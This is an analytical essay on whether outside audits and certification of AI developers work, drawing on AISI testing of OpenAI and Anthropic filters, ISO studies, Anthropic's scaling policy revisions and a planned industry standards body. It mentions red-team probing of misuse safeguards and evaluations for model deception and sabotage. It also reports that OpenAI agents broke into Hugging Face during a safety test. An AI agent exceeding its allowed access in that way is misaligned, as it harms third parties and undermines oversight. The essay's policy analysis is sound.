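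Starting in May 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, both before and after the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded by changing its products, its enforcement of usage rules and the training of its filters, and UK AISI then tested the safeguards again. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

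Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both institutes tested early versions of the filters Anthropic uses to detect attempts to misuse its models, and found weaknesses before and after deployment. Anthropic fixed several of these individually. One discovery led it to redesign the safeguards, because the same kind of attack could have worked in other forms.

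The companies wrote these accounts and chose which findings to include, and nobody knows how many of the faults their own staff would have found within another month. But the faults were real, and the companies changed their systems after outsiders reported them. The testers also had unusual access to unfinished safeguards and to versions of models with some protections removed, and in busy periods they spoke to the developers weekly or even daily. An auditor who samples a vendor's documents once a year has far less access, so these cases are much stronger evidence for deep, repeated testing than for certification in general.

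Private assessors have begun to do some work of this kind. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four assurance levels. If outsiders tested a product and the developer fixed the faults they found, a buyer has good reason to think the product improved, but weaker evidence about how many faults remain.

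### What older certificates achieved

Researchers have had decades to study certificates in other industries. The closest match to ISO/IEC 42001 is probably ISO 14001, another management-system standard, launched in 1996. To be certified, a factory must review its environmental practices, assign responsibilities and plan how to correct problems. It doesn't have to show that it obeys environmental law more often than before, so a sceptic might expect certification to make no difference.

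Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, tested this in 2005 on 3,709 US facilities subject to clean-air law, of which 151 had ISO 14001 certificates by the end of 2001. They used government records to measure how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility had spent out of compliance. Because facilities that seek certificates may differ from the rest, Potoski and Prakash first modelled which ones would join, using their size, inspections, past violations and other characteristics. They then adjusted for those differences when estimating the effect of certification.

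By one estimate, certification reduced the time a facility spent out of compliance by about seven percentage points, or roughly 25 days a year. The effect was somewhat smaller among facilities that already had perfect records. Facilities with middling records were more likely to join than those that always or never complied.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. On average, the certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of only about four days a year. Most of the 25 days therefore comes from the statistical adjustment, which implies that the certified facilities would have done worse than the others without certification. The adjustment relies partly on the assumption that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. Potoski and Prakash tried other statistical models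 and still found better compliance among certified facilities. But they had no data on whether those facilities had also joined other voluntary programmes, which might account for some of the effect.

They suspect that the outside audit discourages deliberate cheating, while the management system catches violations caused by ignorance. They contrast ISO 14001 with Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's programme, which also required environmental management but did not appear to reduce its members' pollution. The contrast fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the programmes differed in other ways too.

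*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared emissions, rather than legal compliance, at more than 3,000 facilities. It found that those with ISO 14001 certificates cut pollution more than those without, even after allowing for past emissions and violations. The result is more surprising because the standard's monitoring and penalties are weak, which is what the title refers to. Other researchers have found no such benefit, and *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) acknowledged that the question was still in dispute. One possible reason is that certification affects some firms more than others. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) studied US makers of transport equipment and concluded that encouraging certification might be an effective policy for large firms.

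*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared California companies that adopted ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, with similar companies that didn't, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Their sales and employment also grew faster, as Chowdhury (2012) reported in *Harvard Business School Professor Discusses Importance of ISO Standards*, an article on a website sponsored by Lloyd's Register Quality Assurance, a certifier.

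These results are weak evidence that certified companies made better products, because customers may simply have preferred companies with the badge. Matching also can't remove every difference between companies, since one that expects to survive for ten years has more reason to pay for a certificate than one about to close. Still, the ISO studies together suggest that management certificates are more than paperwork. The clean-air study is the most relevant to AI because it checked the certificate against violations that regulators had recorded separately. Nobody has done a similar study of ISO/IEC 42001.

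### A complement to law

The clean-air facilities also faced inspectors who could penalise them. Potoski and Prakash don't claim that voluntary certification can replace mandatory rules, or that ISO 14001 would still work if those rules were weaker. They interviewed nine environmental regulators, who all thought the certificate showed some commitment. One called it the "gold standard" among programmes of its kind, but added that very few regulators would pass a certified facility without scrutiny.

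Brundage and colleagues take a similar view of AI. They want private organisations to do most of the auditing, while governments set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence and penalise negligent work. Their position is close to that of people who want certification to be publicly supervised. The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious. It says that third-party assessments can "help to confirm or build confidence in safety claims", but it leaves developers to judge when they are appropriate and excludes assessments of regulatory compliance from its report. It also warns that, without technical standards for testing frontier models, different assessors' results will be hard to compare.

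Supporters also need most companies to take part. Audits cost money, so if only the responsible developers pay for them, their careless rivals gain an advantage and the public remains exposed to the worst risks. A rival's accident could also hurt the careful companies. Brundage and colleagues point to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, after which public distrust spread well beyond the companies responsible. They hope that demand from customers and insurers will eventually make audits a normal part of entering the market. They also want governments to require audits when buying AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. A developer that depended on those contracts would then have little choice about joining a voluntary scheme.

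## The case that it gives weak evidence and can mislead

Few sceptics object to outsiders examining AI systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties group, accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in people who spot different risks, but says it needs eight factors in place to be effective. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), CDT warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most serious sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

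Other critics object to self-regulation more bluntly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) quotes the Microsoft co-founder on the voluntary measures that the White House and industry were then developing: "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented? No, thanks!" Gates wants mandatory reviews of any AI system that someone could use to design a pandemic. Constantin's *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (2026) reports that Clegg, formerly Meta's president of global affairs, told a conference that AI companies could not go on "marking your own homework" for another ten or twenty years. Clegg wants baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability that apply to everybody, though not necessarily tests before release.

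Gates and Clegg criticise companies that judge themselves, and supporters of certification say outside auditors solve this problem. The sceptics therefore need to show that the faults of self-regulation remain even with an outside auditor.

### Companies that write the standard

The people who write a standard decide what counts as a pass, and an auditor can only apply it. Suppose three developers that now test their models for four, six and ten weeks before release meet to agree on a minimum. The first two will not vote for ten weeks. All three will support four, which they already meet, so they all pass without testing any longer than before. The most careful developer may even question whether it needs the other six weeks.

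The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would face this problem because a body founded by the companies would both write the rules and decide what qualifies someone to check them. Citing reports that followed the original story in The Information, Stan writes that its standards would cover pre-release tests, safety incident reporting and the certification of outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but they reportedly plan to go ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

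A company that controls its own safety standard can change the threshold its models are judged against. Watchorn and Frederiksen, of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, give Google as an example. Its safety framework sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In the February 2025 version, a model reached the first cybersecurity level if its help cut the cost of major cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. Google rewrote the framework that September, so that the help had to be enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". It also introduced harder test problems. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, solved 11 of the 12 older hard problems but none of the 13 new ones. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the older ones. Watchorn and Frederiksen conclude that Gemini 3 Pro may have crossed the old threshold, though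 it fell short of the new one.

The new test problems are easy to defend, because a test can hardly measure further progress once a model solves 11 out of 12 problems. Google also said it had expected the old set to become inadequate, and solving those problems doesn't prove that a model makes attacks ten times cheaper. The change of definition is harder to excuse, because outsiders can try to estimate the cost of an attack, whereas "severe scale" leaves much more to Google's judgment. Watchorn and Frederiksen allow that Google may have acted in good faith, but they complain that outsiders can't tell whether a model is safer or has only been reclassified.

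The main reply is that the companies know things nobody else does. Mark, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes lending the developers' research and safety staff to the committees that write audit rules. A civil servant who has never trained a frontier model could easily require a test that any model passes. Mark adds that industry capture threatens every regulatory scheme, including today's, in which technology companies influence policy through private lobbying. The companies' knowledge is a good reason to have their engineers on a drafting committee, but it doesn't justify giving them the deciding vote. Mark's proposal also includes independent directors and a supervising government agency.

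Another reply is that the alternative may be no check at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* says that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is an overstatement, because American and British government testers also do evaluations. Still, a buyer in 2026 usually has to choose between an industry-influenced standard and the company's word. A rule requiring four weeks of testing has some value if a fourth developer currently tests for three days.

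### A pledge that its author narrowed

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time.

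Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language. It also moved some of the company's earlier commitments, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. The old policy required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The new policy drops both the threshold and the requirement. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do.

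Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for replacing some of its old commitments. It had found its capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. It wrote that it could have defined those safeguards so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. It now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, on which it grades itself, and regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

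Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but then warmed to it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and a footnote in the old policy already let it relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent ones. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company won't keep, and they value the risk reports, which also cover some models the public never sees. But they say Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework", because it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact.

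Nobody had issued a certificate for this company pledge. But suppose an auditor had certified Anthropic's compliance with its own policy in January and again in March. Both certificates could have been accurate and identically worded, although the second covered weaker promises. Version 3.0 soon went out of date too, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. A certificate of this kind has to name the version, and its reader has to know what changed between versions.

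The episode also weakens the case for the obvious remedy of making companies write stricter standards for themselves. Williams and Freund report that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. If a company both sets the limit and tests its own models against it, a stricter limit increases the temptation to misread the results. Having an outside assessor do the testing could help, even if the company still wrote the standard.

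### What leaves a record

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, studied how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors can rarely judge directly how well a surgeon operates or a lecturer teaches. Power argued that they therefore examine the systems an organisation uses to check itself, and that organisations rearrange themselves to produce records for auditors. Sometimes the audit becomes a ritual with little effect on the real work, and sometimes it changes the work because people try to satisfy its measures. In both cases, the public may be reassured by an audit that provides very little evidence about the quality of the work.

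The same could easily happen to the hospital's vendor. Suppose two of its engineers look for records that confuse the program, such as a chart that mixes up two patients with the same name. With an audit due in June, their manager asks them to spend the spring writing a risk policy and making sure everyone has completed the training course. The auditor can confirm both in a morning, but no document lists the confusing charts the engineers would have found in those three months.

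The gap is wider for frontier developers because the most dangerous abilities are among the hardest to measure. Anthropic writes that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those tests don't establish that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models become available before such studies finish.

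Procedures are much easier to check, and Anthropic's policy on outside checks reflects this. According to Williams and Freund, a third party reviews every year whether the company has followed its main procedural commitments. The policy requires an independent review of a risk report only if the model is "highly capable", which they call a very high bar, and the company has significantly redacted the report. So for the models of early 2026, the only guaranteed outside check was of procedure. Anthropic said in February that it was already piloting the fuller review.

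Narrow rules can do similar damage. CDT cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. That law was compulsory, so making an audit mandatory doesn't fix a narrow scope. The people who define the audit need to include whatever is harming people.

There is good evidence that written rules can make people do real work, contrary to the strongest form of Power's thesis. ISO 14001 is clearly a paperwork standard, yet Potoski and Prakash found that certified factories spent less time in breach of clean-air law. Anthropic says it developed more accurate filters for dangerous content to meet the requirements of its own written policy. But nobody keeps a public count of the allergies that AI summaries omit, so a hospital can't yet tell whether certified vendors behave like the certified factories or like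 the organisations that Power described.

### A badge in place of a law

Voluntary certificates can help stop a law that would have covered vendors who hold none. Suppose a legislator proposes compulsory testing for AI that hospitals use, and an industry witness tells the committee that the leading vendors already hold independent certificates. The committee has forty other bills to consider, and nobody asks to see a scope statement. It drops the bill, partly because of the testimony.

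In comments collected by NTIA, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called voluntary measures insufficient because a mechanism has to affect what developers care about most. It did not want AI to become "another age of self-regulation". The timing of the White House accord fits this worry, although the accord may be a result of opposition to new AI laws rather than a cause of it. On 27 September 2026, two days before the signing, Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026) reported that Trump had publicly dismissed calls for such laws as a "hoax". Years of voluntary frameworks had not satisfied other governments either. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a week before the signing, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI.

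Voluntary rules can also become law. Anthropic says that its policy and those that followed helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, all of which call for frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund agree that the company frameworks were a foundation for these rules. This counts strongly against the claim that voluntary schemes simply displace legislation. It also partly supports the complaint about who writes the standard, since legislators took up a practice that the leading developers had already adopted. Anthropic had also expected that models reaching its thresholds would prompt governments to act, but it concedes that this mostly did not happen.

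A law can be a poor standard too. Clegg called the EU's AI Act a "dog's dinner" because the Commission proposed it before ChatGPT existed and lawmakers then added generative AI to a bill designed for something else. He used to speak for Meta, one of the companies the Act regulates, but he has the order of events right.

The worry about shielding companies is better founded than the worry about delay. If a certified summariser leaves out an allergy and a patient dies, the vendor can tell reporters and other customers that it did everything an independent auditor asked. That helps the vendor even if the audit never tested for missing allergies.

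### Small and open-weight developers

An audit costs much the same whether the company has ten customers or ten thousand. A $150,000 audit would take 0.05% of revenue from a vendor with $300 million in sales, but 15% from a startup with $1 million. Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, warned in a comment quoted by NTIA that a mandatory certification licence would create a "regulatory moat" around large companies. The law doesn't require a voluntary certificate, but if every hospital, insurer and government department insists on one, a startup that can't afford it is just as thoroughly shut out. Desai concedes that assurance too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market, and wants the requirements to match the risks.

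A standard might require a developer to watch how people use its model and to cut off those who misuse it. A company that runs its model on its own computers can do this, but the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot, however careful it was before release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell their leading models as services, so they could write such a rule with little burden to themselves.

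The rule may still be right. Once someone has downloaded a model that can help make a weapon, the developer can't take it back, and a safety standard should account for that. The rule is much harder to justify for a model that is too weak to help make one. A fair standard would also count it as an advantage of open weights that an assessor can examine the model for as long as they like without the developer's permission.

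When rivals write such rules together, they also raise questions under antitrust law. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited people to join the US association that publishes the model electrical code, so that they could vote against allowing plastic pipe. The proposal to allow it lost by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the code's adoption by many governments did not make the campaign immune from antitrust law. Opponents of plastic pipe had also raised safety objections, and votes on an AI standard could be similarly hard to judge, because a real hazard and a commercial motive can support the same vote.

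US courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, so writing rules with competitors isn't automatically illegal. An AI standard would be easier to defend if it had open membership, published its reasons and let companies that fail appeal. An agreement not to release models until they pass a shared test is a harder case. It would address the problem that led Anthropic to narrow its pledge, because no company would have to hold back alone. But competitors would be agreeing to keep products off the market, and they would have to show that safety required it.

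## The case for certification under public supervision

Competitors who agree on a shared safety test face less legal risk if a statute requires them to agree and a public body can overturn their decisions. American stockbrokers have worked under such an arrangement since the 1930s. Supporters of public supervision for AI certification would keep the private assessors but have a public body approve the standards, license the assessors and punish anyone who cheated.

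Supporters of public supervision argue that voluntary certification goes wrong because nobody has authority over the companies and their auditors. If three developers that test for four, six and ten weeks agreed on a four-week minimum, an agency that had to approve the rule could send it back and ask why the most careful of them needs ten. Licensing would also give auditors more to lose by passing a bad client. An auditor with thirty clients, each paying $200,000 a year, loses $200,000 a year if it fails one and that client leaves. If it could lose its licence for passing a bad client, it would be risking all $6 million.

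Statutory penalties for bad audits work only if the agency finds out about those audits. An auditor risks very little if nobody re-examines its work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July 2026 that design choices would decide whether a regulator modelled on FINRA worked. The choices that matter most here are who writes the rules, who pays, who can expel a company and who can overrule the body.

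### Three designs

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a US standards body overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US.

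Fathom, an American nonprofit, promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to verify developers who volunteer. IVOs could compete, and each developer would choose one. A California bill, SB 813, would create a public commission to set standards and license IVOs, and would give verified companies some protection from liability.

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, proposes that Congress create an agency and require every developer above a certain size to join a self-regulatory organisation. The Frontier Model Forum could become that organisation, since by April 2026 every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it.

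| | FINRA-style standards body | IVOs | Compulsory self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The body, which consults developers on its first tests | A public commission sets standards; each IVO decides how to verify them | A board of member companies and independent directors |
| Who pays | Mostly the industry | Developers, through fees to the IVO they choose | Member companies, through fees |
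| Who can expel | Not settled; later, failing the test would keep a model off the US market | The IVO can withdraw its verification, and the commission can withdraw the IVO's licence | The organisation, which can also fine developers and suspend models |
| Who can overrule | The federal government, through an agency not yet named | The commission | The supervising agency |

Hassabis doesn't say in his essay who would decide when the tests are good enough to make compulsory, a step that would probably need a new law. He gives independent experts and open-source developers places on the board, but he mentions the independent majority only in the interview in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Over time, the body would write its own secret tests, so that developers couldn't tune their models to pass them, and would replace tests that had become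 too easy.

The "Frontier Lab" label could also mislead customers. Under Hassabis's plan, a company earns it when its model scores high enough on a set of benchmarks. The title is supposed to carry prestige, which might persuade companies to volunteer. It would show that a company's models are powerful, but a customer could easily think it meant they had passed a safety test.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would give a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration the power to block unsafe models, according to Axios. Hassabis and Amodei agree that some models should need approval before release, and differ mainly over who should decide. An industry-funded body could pay enough to hire people who would otherwise work for the developers, while a government agency would depend less on those developers for its budget.

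IVOs have a clear advantage for the hospital choosing a program to summarise patient records, because one could specialise in medical software and test whether summaries omit allergies, whereas Hassabis and Thomas both concentrate on frontier developers and the gravest risks. But developers might choose the most lenient IVO. A closely related proposal tries to prevent this by removing every member's legal protection if one member's safety lapse makes the private body lose its government certification. Careful companies would then have a reason to avoid lax bodies.

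Thomas doubts that this would work in a specialised body with only a few members, because peer pressure would be too weak. A careful company also can't see its rivals' records, so it could lose its protection over a fault it had no way of noticing.

Thomas also criticises schemes in which the government sets only the outcomes it wants and licenses private auditors to check them. The government has to develop and run its own tests to know whether the auditors' results are valid, which duplicates their work. This probably overstates the duplication, since an agency could repeat just one test in twenty, chosen at random. But it would still need staff who could run the tests properly.

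Thomas's own design depends on compulsory membership. A developer that tests for ten weeks can lose customers to one that tests for four, and a ten-week rule that binds both removes that disadvantage. Small changes to the rules, such as an updated benchmark, could take effect at once, though the agency could suspend them. Larger changes would go through public comment and take months. If a model scored above a threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the developer released the model without doing so, the organisation could suspend it, and the agency might go to court if the organisation did nothing.

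The board is the weak part of this plan. Each member company would have a seat, and Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members. FINRA must have a majority of directors from outside the industry. For a board with a dozen company seats, the same rule would require at least thirteen independent directors, making at least twenty-five in all. With fewer independents, the companies could outvote them, and the agency would have to catch every weak rule afterwards.

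### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In the summer of 2026, the US government seemed ready to provide public supervision. Six days after Hassabis published the proposal, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Under the plan, an independent AI regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees FINRA. The regulator's funding and tests were still undecided.

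The developers had commercial reasons to welcome certification under public supervision. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily, and the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, Axios reports. OpenAI had also changed the launch of a model at the government's request. Both companies called the government's demands excessive. With a test whose rules were published, they would at least have known in advance what they had to do.

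The plan then stalled. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese report by 李 based on The Information's reporting, gives the fullest account. The White House had drafted an executive order, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on industry standards before the government became more involved.

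The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began their discussions before Amodei called, on 12 September, for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the joint work and traced the idea to Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

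According to 李, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would specify how developers should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made, in addition to its work on testing, incident reporting and auditors. This could be useful, because an auditor has nothing definite to check when a developer promises only to test "thoroughly".

In September, the founders had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, already does some of this work, but some people in the working group thought it lacked the resources to cover everything. The founders also had not settled who could join. They didn't expect to assess Meta or most open-source developers in the first round, though these developers could be included later if they built a sufficiently capable model. Stan notes that nobody had set out the Authority's enforcement powers.

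The list of possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and two former White House technology advisers, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, a CAISI adviser who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject very well, but both would have a conflict of interest. METR might need a certificate from the Authority that Barnes was advising, and Christiano would be helping to set standards for OpenAI.

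Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez sells a competing product, but his complaint applies to the plan's weakest point. If the Authority set a rule that kept Cohere's model off the market, Cohere would have no equivalent of the SEC to appeal to. Congress protects brokers from antitrust liability when they agree on standards through FINRA, but a body the companies set up alone would not have that protection.

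The Authority's status in early December 2026 is unclear. The founders' target date has not passed, but the last detailed reports appear to date from late September, when the Authority had no confirmed leader, membership rules or penalties. It could still fill a gap in the White House accord, which obliges six companies to hire outside auditors but sets no qualifications for them. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would then have to accept auditors approved by a body that three of their competitors founded.

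### Chemicals, nuclear power and stockbrokers

Responsible Care is a precedent for a standards body without a public supervisor. The US chemical industry's trade association adopted this programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members agreed to follow codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. In the programme's early years, the association did not require outside audits or punish members that ignored the codes.

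Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared the progress of members and non-members, using the toxic releases that thousands of chemical plants had reported to the US government from 1987 to 1996. Members improved no faster, and by some measures more slowly. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted for the kinds of companies that joined. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The figure depends on that adjustment, but neither study found evidence that the programme worked.

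Environmental law applied to these plants throughout, so having a regulator isn't enough if it has no part in the industry's own scheme. But public supervision of the scheme may not be what was missing. The ISO 14001 factories had better results with outside auditors and a standard that no public body approved, which gives some support to the view that a good private audit can work without public supervision.

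Large companies designed both the Standards Authority and Responsible Care after alarming incidents. In the Authority's case, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, during a safety test. The Authority plans to certify auditors, which the chemical programme lacked at first, and a handful of AI developers can watch one another more easily than a much larger number of chemical companies could. However, AI developers publish no figures comparable to the toxic releases that chemical plants had to report every year, which eventually let researchers discover that Responsible Care was failing.

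Nuclear power is a more encouraging case. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and every company that runs a US power reactor belongs to it. Inspection teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each site about every two years and grade it. A bad grade can raise the company's premium with the industry's mutual insurer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can shut a reactor down, backs up the institute.

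It took all of this pressure to change the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The institute's inspectors recognised the problem early, and the institute criticised the plant's management repeatedly in the 1980s. This had little effect until the plant stopped earning money in 1987, when the Commission closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then told the owner's board that the company's management had to change, and its top executives left.

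US reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% in the early 2000s. Since unplanned shutdowns cut output, the rise suggests that operators were running their plants better. But the Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the institute.

Nuclear operators and AI developers share the fear that one company's accident could turn the public against all of them. But in the institute's early decades, most utilities sold electricity in their own territories and lost nothing by teaching one another, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. The institute also keeps its grades confidential. This suits insurers and the regulator, who can act on them privately, but a hospital buying an AI system would learn nothing from a grade it couldn't see. Insurance premiums can reward good practice,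 but the worst accident would cost far more than insurers would pay. Thomas points out that private insurers together offer policies of only $500 million for nuclear accidents, less than the cover for a single commercial aircraft.

Hassabis, Thomas and the Standards Authority's founders all cite FINRA as the model. Every US brokerage firm has to join it. It has more than 3,000 members, and the industry funds its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. It writes rules, inspects firms, imposes fines and can bar a broker for life. The SEC must approve its important rules and can reverse its minor ones. A firm that disputes a penalty can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

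Industry bodies under public supervision have a mixed record. In 1994 two finance professors noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares would pay at least $250 for the gap, compared with $125 for a gap of one eighth. The industry's own body, FINRA's predecessor, supervised the dealers and had let this go on. The SEC, which oversaw that body, then required it to put more outsiders on its board, including representatives of the public. This is fairly good evidence that such bodies protect their members and that a public supervisor can correct them, though in this case the correction came after investors had paid for the wider gap.

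The failure to catch Bernard Madoff's fraud, which cost investors billions, is harder to defend. FINRA and its predecessor had inspected his brokerage for years, and the SEC had received detailed warnings. FINRA replied that Madoff ran the fraud through an investment-advice business outside its authority. An AI auditor could use the same defense for missing a dangerous model that a company used only internally, if certification covered only models on sale.

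Thomas reports that the SEC has compared this arrangement with the alternatives and consistently concluded that its benefits outweigh the risks of capture and protectionism. The SEC is not a neutral judge, because the arrangement saves it from inspecting 3,000 firms itself. Critics still complain that FINRA is too secretive and has a conflict of interest because it spends the fines it collects.

US courts may also limit how much power a private body can have. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private organisation probably can't use such power without government review. Thomas would therefore give the supervising agency the final say on rules and penalties. A Standards Authority without a supervisor could set conditions for its own members, but it couldn't ban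 anyone from selling AI.

Having fewer companies to supervise helps in some ways. With a dozen members, a supervisor could follow every rule change, and no member could go unnoticed among many others, as Madoff did. Even if the body cost as much as FINRA, each developer's share would be about $108 million, which is affordable for companies that spend billions on computing. Expulsion would be much harder, though. When FINRA closes a small brokerage, its customers can move to another. Suspending one of the leading AI models might interrupt work in thousands of hospitals, banks and government offices, and the developer would certainly raise this with the agency. Fines, or a delay to the next model, are more credible threats.

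FINRA also knows what to look for. Trades leave records, and an inspector can compare the price a customer paid with the market price at that moment. AI inspectors have no equally settled way to tell whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Public supervision can force a developer to have its model tested and report the result, but it can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

### Who would supervise

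A government with the power to overrule weak standards could also use it against good ones. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator under White House control. The events of June make political control a reasonable worry, since a government that can freeze a company's models overnight could also press a standards body to pass a favoured company or fail a critic. Fixed terms for directors, published reasons for decisions and appeals to a court would help, and FINRA's system already allows such appeals.

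Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* that self-regulatory organisations can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, wants some way to ensure that AI developers' decisions serve the public interest. Both arguments support the case for an agency with its own inspectors and the power to punish. An agency that relied on the industry body's reports would learn about a problem only when that body chose to report it.

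Secrecy inside companies makes this a practical concern. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored concerns its staff raised about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident. An auditor hired to check formal controls might never hear of such warnings. Inspectors who could interview staff and demand emails would be much more likely to learn of them, particularly if the law protected employees who spoke to inspectors.

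Thomas considers this kind of organisation the most politically realistic route to regulation. People who want to exempt AI companies from state laws need votes from people who want binding safety rules, so Congress could give each side what it wants in one bill. That bargain looked distant in the autumn of 2026, when President Trump still opposed federal legislation. According to Duball, Congress was at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive" and thought technological progress had made earlier House proposals obsolete.

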